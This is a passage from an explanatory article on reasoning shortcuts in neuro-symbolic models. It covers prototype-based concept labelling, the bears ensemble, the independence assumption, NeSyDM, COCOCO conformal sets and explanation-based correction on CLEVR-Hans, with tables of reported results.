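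### The guarantee and its clustering assumption

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also show that the remaining shortcuts are the readings that give correct labels and read every labelled concept value correctly. If every value has a labelled example, no shortcuts remain. Annotating every occurrence of those values would achieve no more.

The result assumes that the embeddings form clusters. All inputs with the same concept value must lie closest to one centroid, and inputs with different values must lie closest to different centroids, although a cluster may start out with the wrong name. Because this assumption excludes collapse, it leaves only two of the 36 readings that fit MNIST-EvenOdd, the intended one and one that swaps each digit with the digit five away. A single labelled digit can decide between them. The theorem does not show that training will produce such clusters.

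One experiment suggests that the assumption can fail even for simple shapes. With perfect clusters, examples of two colours would identify the third by elimination. Andolfi and Giunchiglia left some values without examples and placed the centroids for those values at random near the average of the others. DeepProbLog's concept F1 on Kandinsky patterns fell from 94 to 65 with one value unlabelled and to 42 with two. By a rough calculation, a model that recognised all the labelled values and never the unlabelled ones would score about 75 in the first case and 55 in the second. DeepProbLog scored lower in both, so the rules evidently did not enable it to identify the unlabelled values.

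### Results on shapes and digits

The researchers compared three versions of each design: one without labelled examples, one whose network they first trained on the labelled examples, and one with prototypes. The second version also received more than 150 altered copies of the examples. The table shows concept F1:

| Task and design | No examples | Pretrained on examples | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
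| Kandinsky, DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Kandinsky, Semantic Loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Kandinsky, Logic Tensor Networks | 22 | 90 | 90 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 39 | 95 |

On Kandinsky patterns, little of the rise from 25 to 94 can be credited to prototypes, because pretraining on the same examples already reached 91. All red squares look much alike, so a few of them are enough to train an ordinary classifier. The starting score of 25 is also misleading, because DeepProbLog without examples had not learned the task. It predicted only 50 percent of the labels correctly, which is chance for a yes-or-no label, so its bad concepts were not a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense. Prototypes made more difference to the labels, raising DeepProbLog's accuracy from 81 percent with pretraining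 to 99 percent.

The digits are better evidence because handwriting varies and pretrained networks often lost the correct readings once they began training on sums. Repeating the pretraining before every round helped the Semantic Loss and DeepProbLog, which reached digit F1 scores of 94 and 81, but Logic Tensor Networks reached only 19. Prototypes worked for all three. They were especially useful for the Semantic Loss, which scored only 35 in the same study when combined with reconstruction, the entropy term and concept supervision.

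### Why driving scenes are harder

On BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames and tested DeepProbLog:

| | No examples | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept F1 | 8 | 16 |
| Collapse | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Action F1 | 61 | 41 |

Concept F1 doubled but remained very low, and the standard deviations, 13 and 15 points, are larger than the gain. The fall in collapse is clearer, though it shows only that the model used more combinations of concepts. The action score dropped by 20 points, so a developer would pay a high price for a small improvement in the explanations. (These scores are not directly comparable with the higher ones from the 2023 study, which used a different network.)

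Part of the difficulty is that three of the 21 concepts appear in fewer than 1 percent of the training frames. Some annotations are also wrong, and some depend on earlier frames that the model does not see, for example when a rider has already moved away.

A deeper problem is that some concepts do not describe what is visible. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames with pedestrians crossing the road. The annotators marked "pedestrian" in one but not in the other, where the car had stopped for a red light. The concept they recorded is closer to "a pedestrian is the reason the car stopped". Frames that look alike can differ on that, so no embedding based on appearance will separate them neatly.

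Prototypes for absent concepts have a similar problem. Each driving concept is either present or absent, so the model needs a prototype for "no pedestrian" as well as "pedestrian". Streets without pedestrians have little in common, so their average may not resemble any of them. This can also happen when examples of a concept fall into visually distinct groups, as with "other obstacle". Their average may lie between the groups and closer to a different concept. Using more prototypes per concept might help, but each group would need its own labelled examples.

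### The cost of annotation

The prototype method greatly reduces the labelling needed for shapes and digits. The MNIST-EvenOdd training set contains 13,440 digit images, and the method needs labels for ten. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared it with concept supervision on every 4 and 9, which takes about 3,360 labels if all the training pairs are equally common. The Kandinsky training set contains 36,000 objects, and the method uses nine labelled ones. For BDD-OIA, it uses 126 labelled frames out of 16,082, which is under 1 percent, but labelling 21 concepts per frame still takes 2,646 annotations.

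The Kandinsky figure leaves out some requirements. The method needs an object detector, which the researchers trained on copies of the same labelled examples. A developer must also specify in advance that shape and colour are separate concepts, and needs more annotated images to check the result, because good labels alone do not show that the prototypes have worked.

In some tasks, developers can add more task labels instead of labelling concepts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds sums such as 0 + 2 = 2 to MNIST-Half, without annotating any digits. In theory, that one sum is enough because it fixes the value of 2, and the existing sums 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 then fix 3 and 4. Kandinsky patterns have no equivalent unless the developer adds a rule that mentions a particular colour or shape.

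### A 2026 follow-up

Prototypes still need a rule-based loss designed for each task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* replaces this loss with a list of valid solutions prepared in advance. For two digits that sum to 10, the list includes (2, 8) and (3, 7). The method, Soft-PNet, keeps several candidate solutions for each training example, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average.

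The study also reran the earlier prototype method with the Semantic Loss and found it less reliable than originally reported. On MNIST-EvenOdd, its digit accuracy averaged 85.4 percent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 17.2, because some runs still learned shortcuts. The original paper had reported 98 percent with a standard deviation of 1. Soft-PNet reached 96.4 percent with a standard deviation of 6.3. A developer who trains only one model therefore cannot assume that it has avoided shortcuts.

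Soft-PNet and the earlier method had similar concept accuracy on Kandinsky patterns, at 90.3 and 91.5 percent respectively. The labelled examples were essential on MNIST-EvenOdd, where searching through valid solutions without them identified only 27 percent of the digits correctly. The researchers left BDD-OIA to future work.

### When the labelled examples share a confound

A prototype represents whatever its labelled examples have in common, which may not be the intended concept. Suppose a developer labels three Kandinsky objects: a red square, a blue circle and a yellow triangle. Each shape and each colour has an example, as the method requires. But the shape network can classify all three correctly by colour, and the colour network can classify them by shape. This swap still satisfies the rule, because the rule treats shape and colour alike. The model then fits every label and every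 example, but when it reports an object's shape, it is describing the object's colour.

The clustering assumption does not exclude this either, since objects of one colour also form a cluster. The choice of examples prevents it. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's nine objects appear to cover every pairing of shape and colour, so that red occurs with all three shapes and a network that confused shape with colour would misclassify some of the examples. They did not test a set in which shape and colour coincide.

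In a driving dataset, the few frames labelled "pedestrian" might all show zebra crossings, and the prototype could then respond to the crossing instead of the pedestrian. The developer can fix this by adding a frame with a pedestrian elsewhere, but only after thinking to check for that overlap. Covering every combination of concepts is impractical, because 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations.

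## Models that report doubt about their own concepts

Some shortcuts may remain even after a developer has labelled a few examples. The model would still be useful if it indicated which of its concepts to distrust. In ordinary neuro-symbolic models, a high probability from the concept extractor is not a reliable sign that a concept is right, because these models are very confident in wrong concepts too.

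In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) tested DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, whose training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The model got 98 percent of the sums right but only 43 percent of the digits. If every ordered pair is equally common, 0s and 1s make up 43 percent of the digits, so the model apparently read those two correctly and misread every 2, 3 and 4. On digit pairs absent from training, it got only 6 percent of the sums right. The only one of those pairs without a 2, 3 or 4 is 1 + 1, which accounts for about the same share.

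The researchers compared confidence with accuracy using the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated probability, measures the gap between the average probability and the share of correct predictions in each group, and averages the gaps. A model that assigns 90 percent probability to its predictions and is right nine times in ten has an error of zero. DeepProbLog's error was 2 percent for the sums and 69 percent for the digits, and the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks had similar results. A model that was always certain and right 43 percent of the time would have an error of 57 percent, so the calculation must differ somewhat from the usual one, and the figures are safer for comparing methods than as absolute values. A user who checked only the model's confidence in its sums would find it well calibrated and would not discover the problem with the digits.

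### Mixing the readings that fit

Besides the intended reading, the two shortcuts already described fit the sums in MNIST-Half:

| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First shortcut | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second shortcut | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The labels fit all three rows equally well, so a model that reflected this would spread its probability evenly over them. For images of a 2 and a 3, it would give (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1) a probability of one third each. All three pairs add up to 5, so the model would still answer 5 with certainty. For images of a 0 and a 1, it would be certain of both digits, because they are read the same way in all three rows.

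A shortcut-aware model is one that mixes the fitting remappings in this way. If g is the true concept vector, its concept probabilities are

p(c | g) = Σ ω_α · 1{c = α(g)}, with the sum running over the fitting remappings α,

where the weights ω_α are positive and add up to 1. The labels stay correct, as with any mixture of fitting remappings, and uncertainty arises only where the remappings disagree about g. Marconato and colleagues prove that if every fitting remapping reads g correctly, no choice of weights can make the model uncertain about it. If the remappings give g several different values, some choice of weights spreads the probability evenly over those values, although the best weights for one concept vector may be worse for another. The proof assumes that each input shows its concepts unambiguously and that the rules give each concept vector one label.

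### How bears trains an ensemble

No one can list all the fitting remappings for a realistic task, let alone train a network for each. The method of Marconato and colleagues, called bears (for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts"), trains a handful of concept extractors that agree on the labels and disagree on the concepts as much as possible:

1. The first extractor learns from the labels in the usual way.
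2. The second learns from the same labels, but its training objective also rewards it for giving different concept probabilities from the first.
3. Each later extractor is rewarded for differing from the average of all the extractors so far.
4. For a new input, bears averages the probabilities that the extractors give to each whole concept vector, and the rules derive the label from this average.

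The t-th extractor maximises

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(C | x) ‖ average of p₁(C | x), …, p_t(C | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(C | x)).

The first term rewards correct labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new extractor's concept distribution is from the average. That average includes the new extractor, so KL cannot exceed log t, which limits the reward for differing from the average. H is the new extractor's entropy, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights that the developer sets.

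Suppose the first extractor has learned the first shortcut in the table. If a second extractor learned the same shortcut, it would fit the labels but get no reward for disagreeing. If it learned the intended reading or the second shortcut instead, it would fit the labels equally well and get the reward. Reading a 0 or a 1 differently would also count as disagreement, but it would make some sums wrong. The extractors therefore still agree on the concepts that the labels determine.

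### Calibration compared with standard methods

The study compared bears with general-purpose ways of making neural networks less overconfident. Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and averages the results. The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained network's weights and averages over networks drawn from it. A plain deep ensemble trains several networks and encourages them to differ, but without regard to how the rules constrain the concepts. The table gives the calibration error for concepts in percent, on the same kinds of inputs as in training:

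| Task and design | Unmodified | Dropout | Laplace | Plain ensemble | bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog | 69 | 69 | 65 | 64 | 37 |
| MNIST-Half, Semantic Loss | 71 | 70 | 59 | 64 | 38 |
| MNIST-Half, Logic Tensor Networks | 70 | 69 | 55 | 69 | 36 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 81 | 80 | 78 | 69 | 25 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 82 | 80 | 73 | 77 | 34 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 64 | 62 | 61 | 32 | 11 |
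| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 84 | 83 | 85 | 79 | 58 |

Dropout and the Laplace approximation barely help a model report doubt about its concepts because they only produce variations on one trained network. A network that reads 2 as 3 and a network that reads 2 as 4 have quite different weights, and small changes to one do not produce the other. A plain ensemble can in principle contain both, but nothing in its training encourages its members to learn different readings that fit the labels.

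Label accuracy did not fall much. It stayed at about 99 percent on MNIST-Half and rose from 71 to 93 percent for DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd. On BDD-OIA, the action score fell from 72 to 70. Concept accuracy mostly did not improve. On MNIST-Half, bears still identified only 43 percent of the digits correctly, but it no longer reported high confidence in the rest.

With the Semantic Loss, bears improved the calibration of the labels less than it did with DeepProbLog. On unseen digit pairs from MNIST-Half, it cut the calibration error for sums from 92 to 39 percent with DeepProbLog but only from 95 to 75 percent with the Semantic Loss, where it did no better than the Laplace approximation. The likely reason is again that the Semantic Loss model predicts sums with a separate small network, whose confidence need not fall when the digits are uncertain.

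A model can have a low calibration error without being uncertain about the right concepts. A model that gave every digit a probability of 10 percent for every image would be almost perfectly calibrated on ordinary digit data, but its probabilities would be uninformative. MNIST-Half is a better test than MNIST-EvenOdd, where every digit is ambiguous, because on MNIST-Half a good model has to be certain about some digits and uncertain about others. On MNIST-Half, bears was uncertain about every value except 0. Some doubt about the value "1" is justified, even though all three readings map an image of a 1 to the correct value, because the second shortcut also maps a 3 to 1.

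The method takes more computing time. Marconato and colleagues used five extractors for the digit tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA. On MNIST-Half, the fifth extractor took about seven times as long per training step as ordinary DeepProbLog.

### Choosing which concepts to annotate

A model that is uncertain about the right concepts can also reduce the amount of concept labelling needed. In active learning, a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Marconato and colleagues tried this on a version of the Kandinsky task. They first labelled ten red squares, since the model could not learn the task without any labelled objects. Then they repeatedly labelled the ten objects whose combination of shape and colour the model was most uncertain about, and continued training.

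With bears, DeepProbLog predicted more than 90 percent of the concepts correctly after 50 queries. Without bears, it levelled off at around 75 percent, the same as when the researchers picked objects at random. Small differences in an overconfident model's certainty evidently don't indicate which concepts are wrong.

On this task, a developer could have done about as well by labelling one object for each of the nine combinations of shape and colour, as in the prototype experiments. Active learning should be more useful in tasks such as driving, where no one can list the combinations in advance, but the study did not test it there.

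### Why a single network usually can't express the doubt

A single extractor would be cheaper than an ensemble. The obstacle is that most extractors predict each concept independently given the input, which makes the calculations in the inference layer much faster. Take two-bit parity, and suppose the image shows a 1 and a 0, so the label is 1. The labels cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), so a shortcut-aware model should give each a probability of one half. In that mixture, each bit has a probability of 0.5 of being a 1. But if an extractor predicts the bits independently at 0.5 each, it gets this:

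| Bits | Probability | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |

Half the probability lies on pairs with the wrong label. The extractor can predict 1 with certainty only by assigning all the probability to (1, 0) or all of it to (0, 1). The overconfidence therefore comes partly from the architecture, since any uncertainty about the bits would reduce accuracy on the label.

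In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained an independent model on this task 20 times. The model learned the labels in every run. It learned the right bits in nine runs and learned to flip both in the other 11, with high confidence in both cases.

They also prove that, in general, an independent model can express the mixture only if, for every true concept vector, the values that the remappings give it are exactly those obtained by fixing some concepts and letting the others vary freely. For (1, 0), the values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both bits vary, so letting them vary freely would add (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the condition fails. It holds if the label equals the first bit, because then the first bit is fixed and the second can be anything. Expressing every possible weighting is harder still, because it requires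 each true vector to have either one value or two that differ in a single concept.

Van Krieken and colleagues think the tasks that meet the condition are too simple to matter in practice. But partial doubt is possible under ordinary rules. If the rule is that a car stops for a pedestrian or a red light, an independent model can be certain of "pedestrian" and unsure whether there is also a red light. It cannot be unsure which of the two it has seen, because if it gave each a probability of 0.5, the car would stop with a probability of only 0.75.

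An ensemble avoids the obstacle even if each of its members predicts concepts independently. If one member assigns probability 1 to (1, 0) and another assigns probability 1 to (0, 1), their average is the mixture that neither could represent alone. This works only because bears averages the probabilities of whole concept vectors. Averaging each bit separately would reproduce the table above.

### The dispute over independence

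Faronius and Dos Martires had argued that independence does no harm in typical neuro-symbolic tasks, and that more flexible models learn worse concepts. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the task behind this conclusion has no shortcuts for an independent model with a shared reader. Its label is 0 only when both digits are 1. Those examples teach the model to recognise a 1, and the examples with one 1 and one 0 then teach it to recognise a 0. They reran that task alongside parity:

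| Model | Concept accuracy without shortcuts | Calibration error without shortcuts | Calibration error on parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.9 | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| Joint, ordinary training | 69.3 | 29.7 | 45.0 |
| Joint, trained towards even doubt | 75.7 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| One digit after the other, ordinary training | 99.9 | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| One digit after the other, trained towards even doubt | 88.8 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

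The joint model has one output for each of the four pairs of digits. The model that predicts one digit after the other can use the first when predicting the second. "Even doubt" means training rewards the model for spreading its probability equally over all pairs with the correct label.

Assuming that concepts are independent prevents a model from reporting its doubt about them on the parity task, but a flexible model trained in the ordinary way is hardly less overconfident. The training that fixes this lowers accuracy where the labels do determine the concepts, because the model then spreads its confidence across pairs that it could have told apart. A developer should therefore check whether the task has shortcuts before choosing a flexible model.

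DeepProbLog can also represent dependencies between concepts. A programmer can add a hidden variable that selects one of several readings, which turns the model into a mixture. The fixed programs supplied with standard benchmarks do not include such a variable.

### NeSyDM: filling in concepts a few at a time

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, introduces NeSyDM, a single model that can express these mixtures. The paper presents it as the first diffusion model for the concepts of a neuro-symbolic system. NeSyDM starts with every concept masked, or blank. At each step the network takes the image and the concepts filled in so far, predicts all the missing ones independently, and keeps some of the predictions. In the parity example, it might fill in the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. It can then predict the second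 bit with certainty, as 1 if the first is 0 and as 0 if the first is 1. Each step treats the concepts as independent, so the fast calculation methods still apply, but the finished bits always differ. To predict a label, NeSyDM generates many concept vectors, applies the rules to each and takes the most common answer.

Its training objective has three parts. In the first, the model generates a concept vector that fits the known label, masks part of it and learns to restore the masked part. The second rewards the network when the concepts it predicts from partly masked vectors give the correct label under the rules. The third rewards entropy, so that the model covers all the concept vectors that fit rather than settling on one.

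Here is how it compares with bears, using DeepProbLog extractors for bears and NeSyDM's best version for each task:

| Task | Measure | bears | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | Concept accuracy | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| MNIST-Half | Calibration error for concepts | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Concept accuracy | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Calibration error for concepts | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA | Concept F1 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
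| BDD-OIA | Calibration error for concepts | 16.0 | 18.9 |

(The BDD-OIA figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for bears, which come from a different set-up.)

NeSyDM is far better calibrated on the digits, but this depends on which entropy term it uses. The digit results in the table come from a version that measures entropy only over concept vectors that fit the label, which requires compiling the rules into a circuit. A simpler version that ignores the label had a calibration error of 37.9 percent on MNIST-Half, no better than bears. On the BDD-OIA driving task, where only the simpler version was feasible, bears was slightly better calibrated. Marconato and colleagues write in their 2026 overview that NeSyDM matches or improves on the calibration of bears, but this is true only of the digit tasks.

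The higher concept accuracy is harder to interpret because the labels in MNIST-Half fit the two shortcuts as well as the intended reading. A model that splits its probability almost evenly among the three may pick the right digit only because of a slight preference that the data do not justify. On unseen pairs, NeSyDM still got only 28 percent of the sums right.

### Sets of concepts with a guarantee

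Neither bears nor NeSyDM guarantees that the true concepts are among the alternatives to which it assigns high probability. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* introduces COCOCO, a method that offers such a guarantee but needs annotated concepts. It can be added to an already trained model.

It builds on conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible answers. The developer takes a calibration set of examples with known answers and records the probability the model assigned to each correct answer. The developer then chooses a threshold that about 90 percent of these probabilities meet. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose probability meets the threshold. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the set contains the correct answer at least 90 percent of the time,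 however bad the model is, though a bad model produces larger sets.

COCOCO does this separately for the concepts and for the label, then uses the rules to remove whatever does not fit. Suppose the set for the first digit is {3, 8}, the set for the second is {5, 6}, and the set for the sum is {8, 9, 11}. The four pairs add up to 8, 9, 13 and 14. COCOCO removes (8, 5) and (8, 6) because 13 and 14 are not in the set of sums, and it removes 11 because no pair adds up to it. This leaves the pairs (3, 5) and (3, 6) and the sums 8 and 9. One pass is always enough to make the concept and label sets consistent.

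If the label set misses the correct label with probability at most α, and the concept set misses the correct concept vector with probability at most β, then each final set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α − β. For example, if each original set contains the correct answer at least 90 percent of the time, each final set does so at least 80 percent of the time. This guarantee assumes that the rules correctly link true concepts to true labels, and it weakens when they do not. In one image dataset, dogs and horses have identical concepts, as do cars and trucks, so the rules recover the right class only 80 percent of the time. The lower bound for labels then falls to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62, although the measured proportion of final label sets containing the correct label was 0.89.

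The 80 percent guarantee is an average over inputs, so it may not hold for images with pedestrians, for instance, if these are rare. It also stops applying when the inputs change, as they would if a car moved to another country.

The researchers used a fifth of each test set, with its concept annotations, for calibration. On chest X-rays, where the concepts are symptoms and the label is how many there are, a DeepProbLog model trained with concept supervision got the whole concept vector right 47 percent of the time. COCOCO's sets contained the right vector 83 percent of the time and had 2.9 members on average. On restaurant reviews, the sets had about 53 members, too many to read. A variant lets the developer limit the size of the sets and reports the resulting coverage. With at most two labels and five concept vectors, its sets contained the correct symptoms for 89 percent of X-rays.

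On MNIST-EvenOdd, the model had learned a shortcut. Calibration showed that its digit readings were worthless, so the concept set contained all 100 pairs of digits before the rules were applied. The rules cut this to about 12 pairs, with 90 percent coverage. But almost none of that reduction came from the digit network, because the average label set contained 1.55 sums, and by arithmetic alone about 12 pairs of digits produce that many sums.

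The method becomes impractical when there are many concepts. The permitted error is split among them, so with 21 driving concepts and a total of 10 percent, each gets less than half a percent, which makes the individual sets larger. The number of combinations also grows exponentially, and the researchers name BDD-OIA as a case where this becomes a bottleneck. The variant with size limits avoids splitting the permitted error.

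### What "pedestrian or red light, undetermined" tells a user

Suppose a car stops and displays "pedestrian or red light, undetermined". This tells a passenger less than "red light" would, but it isn't false. It also shows that the car's concepts are not good enough to correct by hand or to reuse under new rules. An engineer who adds the ambulance rule can require that the car drive on only if none of the likely alternatives includes a pedestrian. The engineer couldn't take this precaution if the model were certain of "red light".

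For this to work, the model has to report the alternatives together. Listing a 50 percent chance of a pedestrian and a 50 percent chance of a red light separately would suggest a one-in-four chance that neither is present, in which case the car would have had no reason to stop.

A more serious limitation is that an explanation that reports the model's doubt can simply repeat its decision. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the fitting readings of a 4 and an 8 are (4, 8), (5, 7), (6, 6), (7, 5), (8, 4) and (9, 3), which is every pair that adds up to 12 except (3, 9). A fully shortcut-aware model could therefore show a user little more than that the two digits add up to 12. This still helps a developer identify the concepts that need annotation, but it hardly explains to a user why the model gave its answer. The experiments measured calibration and the size of the sets, but not whether people make better decisions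 when a model reports doubt.

### When all the extractors learn the same shortcut

An ensemble of concept extractors is uncertain only where its members disagree. If they all classify pedestrians as red lights, their average is as confident as any one of them. When Marconato and colleagues set the reward for disagreement too low, the extractors tended to converge on a single shortcut, but setting it too high made them predict labels less well. The right setting depends on the task, and they searched for it by checking label accuracy and diversity on validation data.

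The extractors in an ensemble could realistically converge on the same reading, because training favours some readings over others. The ensemble does not need to contain every reading that fits the labels, and two extractors can be enough if they disagree on every ambiguous concept. But on BDD-OIA, 20 extractors can represent at most 20 of the roughly 10⁹⁰³ remappings that fit the labels, so they could easily agree on a concept that the labels do not determine.

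Disagreement between ensemble members can also mislead. On MNIST-Half, an ensemble whose members had learned only the two shortcuts would report a 2 as "3 or 4". The user would be right to distrust this reading, but neither alternative would be the correct digit.

Disagreement between extractors that fit the labels well therefore shows that the labels don't determine a concept. Agreement proves little because, as Marconato and colleagues note in the overview, extractors that fit the labels perfectly must agree if the task has no shortcuts but can also agree if it has some. Detecting a shortcut that all the extractors share requires comparing their predictions with annotated concepts, which COCOCO's calibration step does automatically. If every extractor read 2s as 3s, they would assign the correct value "2" a very low probability on the calibration images, and COCOCO would enlarge the concept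 sets to include it.

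## CLEVR-Hans: a concept-level explanation that exposed a wrong rule

In the cases so far, the models' faults could not be seen in their explanations, and researchers found them mainly by comparing the concepts with annotations. On the CLEVR-Hans data set, the explanation revealed the fault, because the model recognised the concepts well but applied a wrong rule to them.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built CLEVR-Hans from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders. The rest of the name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language. Every object has a shape, size, colour and material, and combinations of these properties define the classes. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three:

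| Class | Rule | Irrelevant property in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. A model that has learned "large grey cube and large cylinder" for class 1 therefore makes no mistakes on the validation images and fails only on the test images. The larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them with an irrelevant property, and some of its rules involve positions or counts.

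### What a heat map leaves out

Heat maps are a common way to find out what an image classifier relied on. They mark the pixels that most influenced the output. Stammer and colleagues first show the limits of heat maps on coloured digits. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, but the pairing changes in the test images. An ordinary network classified 100 percent of the training images correctly but only 23 percent of the test images. It classified one 0 as a 9 because the 0 had the colour of the training 9s. The heat map correctly marked the pixels of the 0 but did not show whether the network had used the digit's shape or colour.

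The same problem arises with a grey cube, whose colour and shape occupy the same pixels. On CLEVR-Hans3, the researchers trained an ordinary network to produce heat maps that matched outlines of the relevant objects. The maps then marked the right objects, but test accuracy rose only from 70.3 to 70.8 percent.

### Explaining the decision by properties

The neuro-symbolic model first lists the objects in the image with their properties, then classifies the list. The network that makes the list uses Slot Attention to separate the objects, and outputs the shape, size, colour, material and position of each. Stammer and colleagues trained this network on the original CLEVR images with all these properties annotated, so it did not have to infer them from class labels. A second network, a Set Transformer, takes the objects in any order and predicts the class. It learns its rule from the class labels.

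That rule is spread across the network's weights, where no one can read it directly, so the explanation has to estimate it and lacks the built-in faithfulness of an explanation from DeepProbLog. The researchers used Integrated Gradients, a technique that moves all the properties from zero to their actual values in small steps and adds up how much each one changes the output. Suppose the score for class 1 were 3 × cube + 2 × grey + 1 × large. A large grey cube would score 6, and the technique would attribute 3 points to "cube", 2 to "grey" and 1 to "large".

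The trained model's explanation gave weight to "grey" as well as to "large" and "cube". Anyone who knows that colour is irrelevant to class 1 can spot this mistake from an ordinary training image, without test images in other colours. But the reader has to know the intended rule, because "large grey cube" is also a sensible rule that fits all the training data, and the explanation doesn't show that it is wrong.

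### Correcting the model through its explanation

Once someone has marked a property that should not count, training adds a penalty for using it:

λ Σ (A_id · ∂/∂z_id Σ_k log ŷ_ik)², with the outer sum running over all images i and properties d.

Here z_id is the value of property d in image i, ŷ_ik is the probability that the model gives to class k, and A_id is 1 if the person marked the property and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the output changes when the property changes slightly, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the simple scoring example, the penalty would push the 2 in front of "grey" towards zero. A person can give a single instruction, "grey never counts", that applies to every image.

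A person can also mark the properties that should count. The penalty is then the squared difference between the explanation and the person's marks. Stammer and colleagues used this second kind of feedback for their main results, which give accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
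| Ordinary network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary network, corrected heat maps | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Neuro-symbolic model, corrected explanations | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

The neuro-symbolic model also learned wrong rules, though it lost less accuracy than the ordinary network. Correcting its explanations recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3. The corrected model was almost perfect when its classifier received the true object properties instead of the extractor's output, so most of the remaining errors came from the extractor misreading objects.

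These results are weak evidence of what a person could achieve by spotting one mistake, because a program supplied the feedback and gave the model the complete true rule for every class. The experiment with the single instruction "grey never counts" is closer to realistic use. The instruction raised test accuracy on class 1 from 53.0 to 83.5 percent, but average accuracy over the three classes only from 81.7 to 83.3. Since the classes are equally large, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 percent on average. The paper describes the overall gain as minor and does not discuss this loss. Even an instruction that is correct for every class, as this one was, can lower accuracy on some of them, so a developer should also check the classes it was not meant to change.

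The explanations also improved less for rules that involve counting. On CLEVR-Hans7, their distance from the true rules fell by 54 percent overall, but by only 29 percent for two classes. One of these classes is defined by a small cyan object in front of two red ones, and the other by three spheres on the left. Stammer and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the Set Transformer's weakness at counting. The form of the explanations may also limit them, because weights on properties can highlight three spheres but cannot represent the requirement that there be three.

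### Adding counterexamples instead

If an explanation shows that colour is the problem, a developer can also collect images in which the colour varies. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, measured how many such images are needed. In their method, one network selects a few concepts that support the right class, a second selects concepts that might mislead, and a third learns to classify correctly from the first selection without being fooled by the second. They compared it with a concept bottleneck model whose final step is a nonlinear network. Test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 was:

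| Images without the irrelevant link | Concept bottleneck model | Neural Concept Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 94.2 |
| 1 percent (105 images) | 94.8 | 97.1 |
| 5 percent (525 images) | 96.1 | 98.9 |
| 20 percent (2,100 images) | 98.1 | 98.8 |

The table shows that a few hundred counterexamples can remove most of the problem without anyone correcting an explanation. It does not show that counterexamples work better than corrections, because both models start well above the 81.7 percent in the earlier study, which used a different extractor. Turan and colleagues write that their method had the highest test accuracy in every setting, but the bottleneck model was slightly ahead when no counterexamples were used.

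A developer can also supply knowledge before training. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) reports that NEUMANN, a rule-learning system, avoided the irrelevant properties with the help of a pretrained extractor and carefully designed background knowledge. The fault persists without such help. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) found that a neuro-symbolic concept learner was still less accurate on test images than on validation images, both on CLEVR-Hans3 and on a modified CLEVR-Hans7.

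### A wrong rule compared with wrong concepts

The fault in CLEVR-Hans is the reverse of a reasoning shortcut:

| | CLEVR-Hans, class 1 | Driving task with a reasoning shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Right | Wrong |
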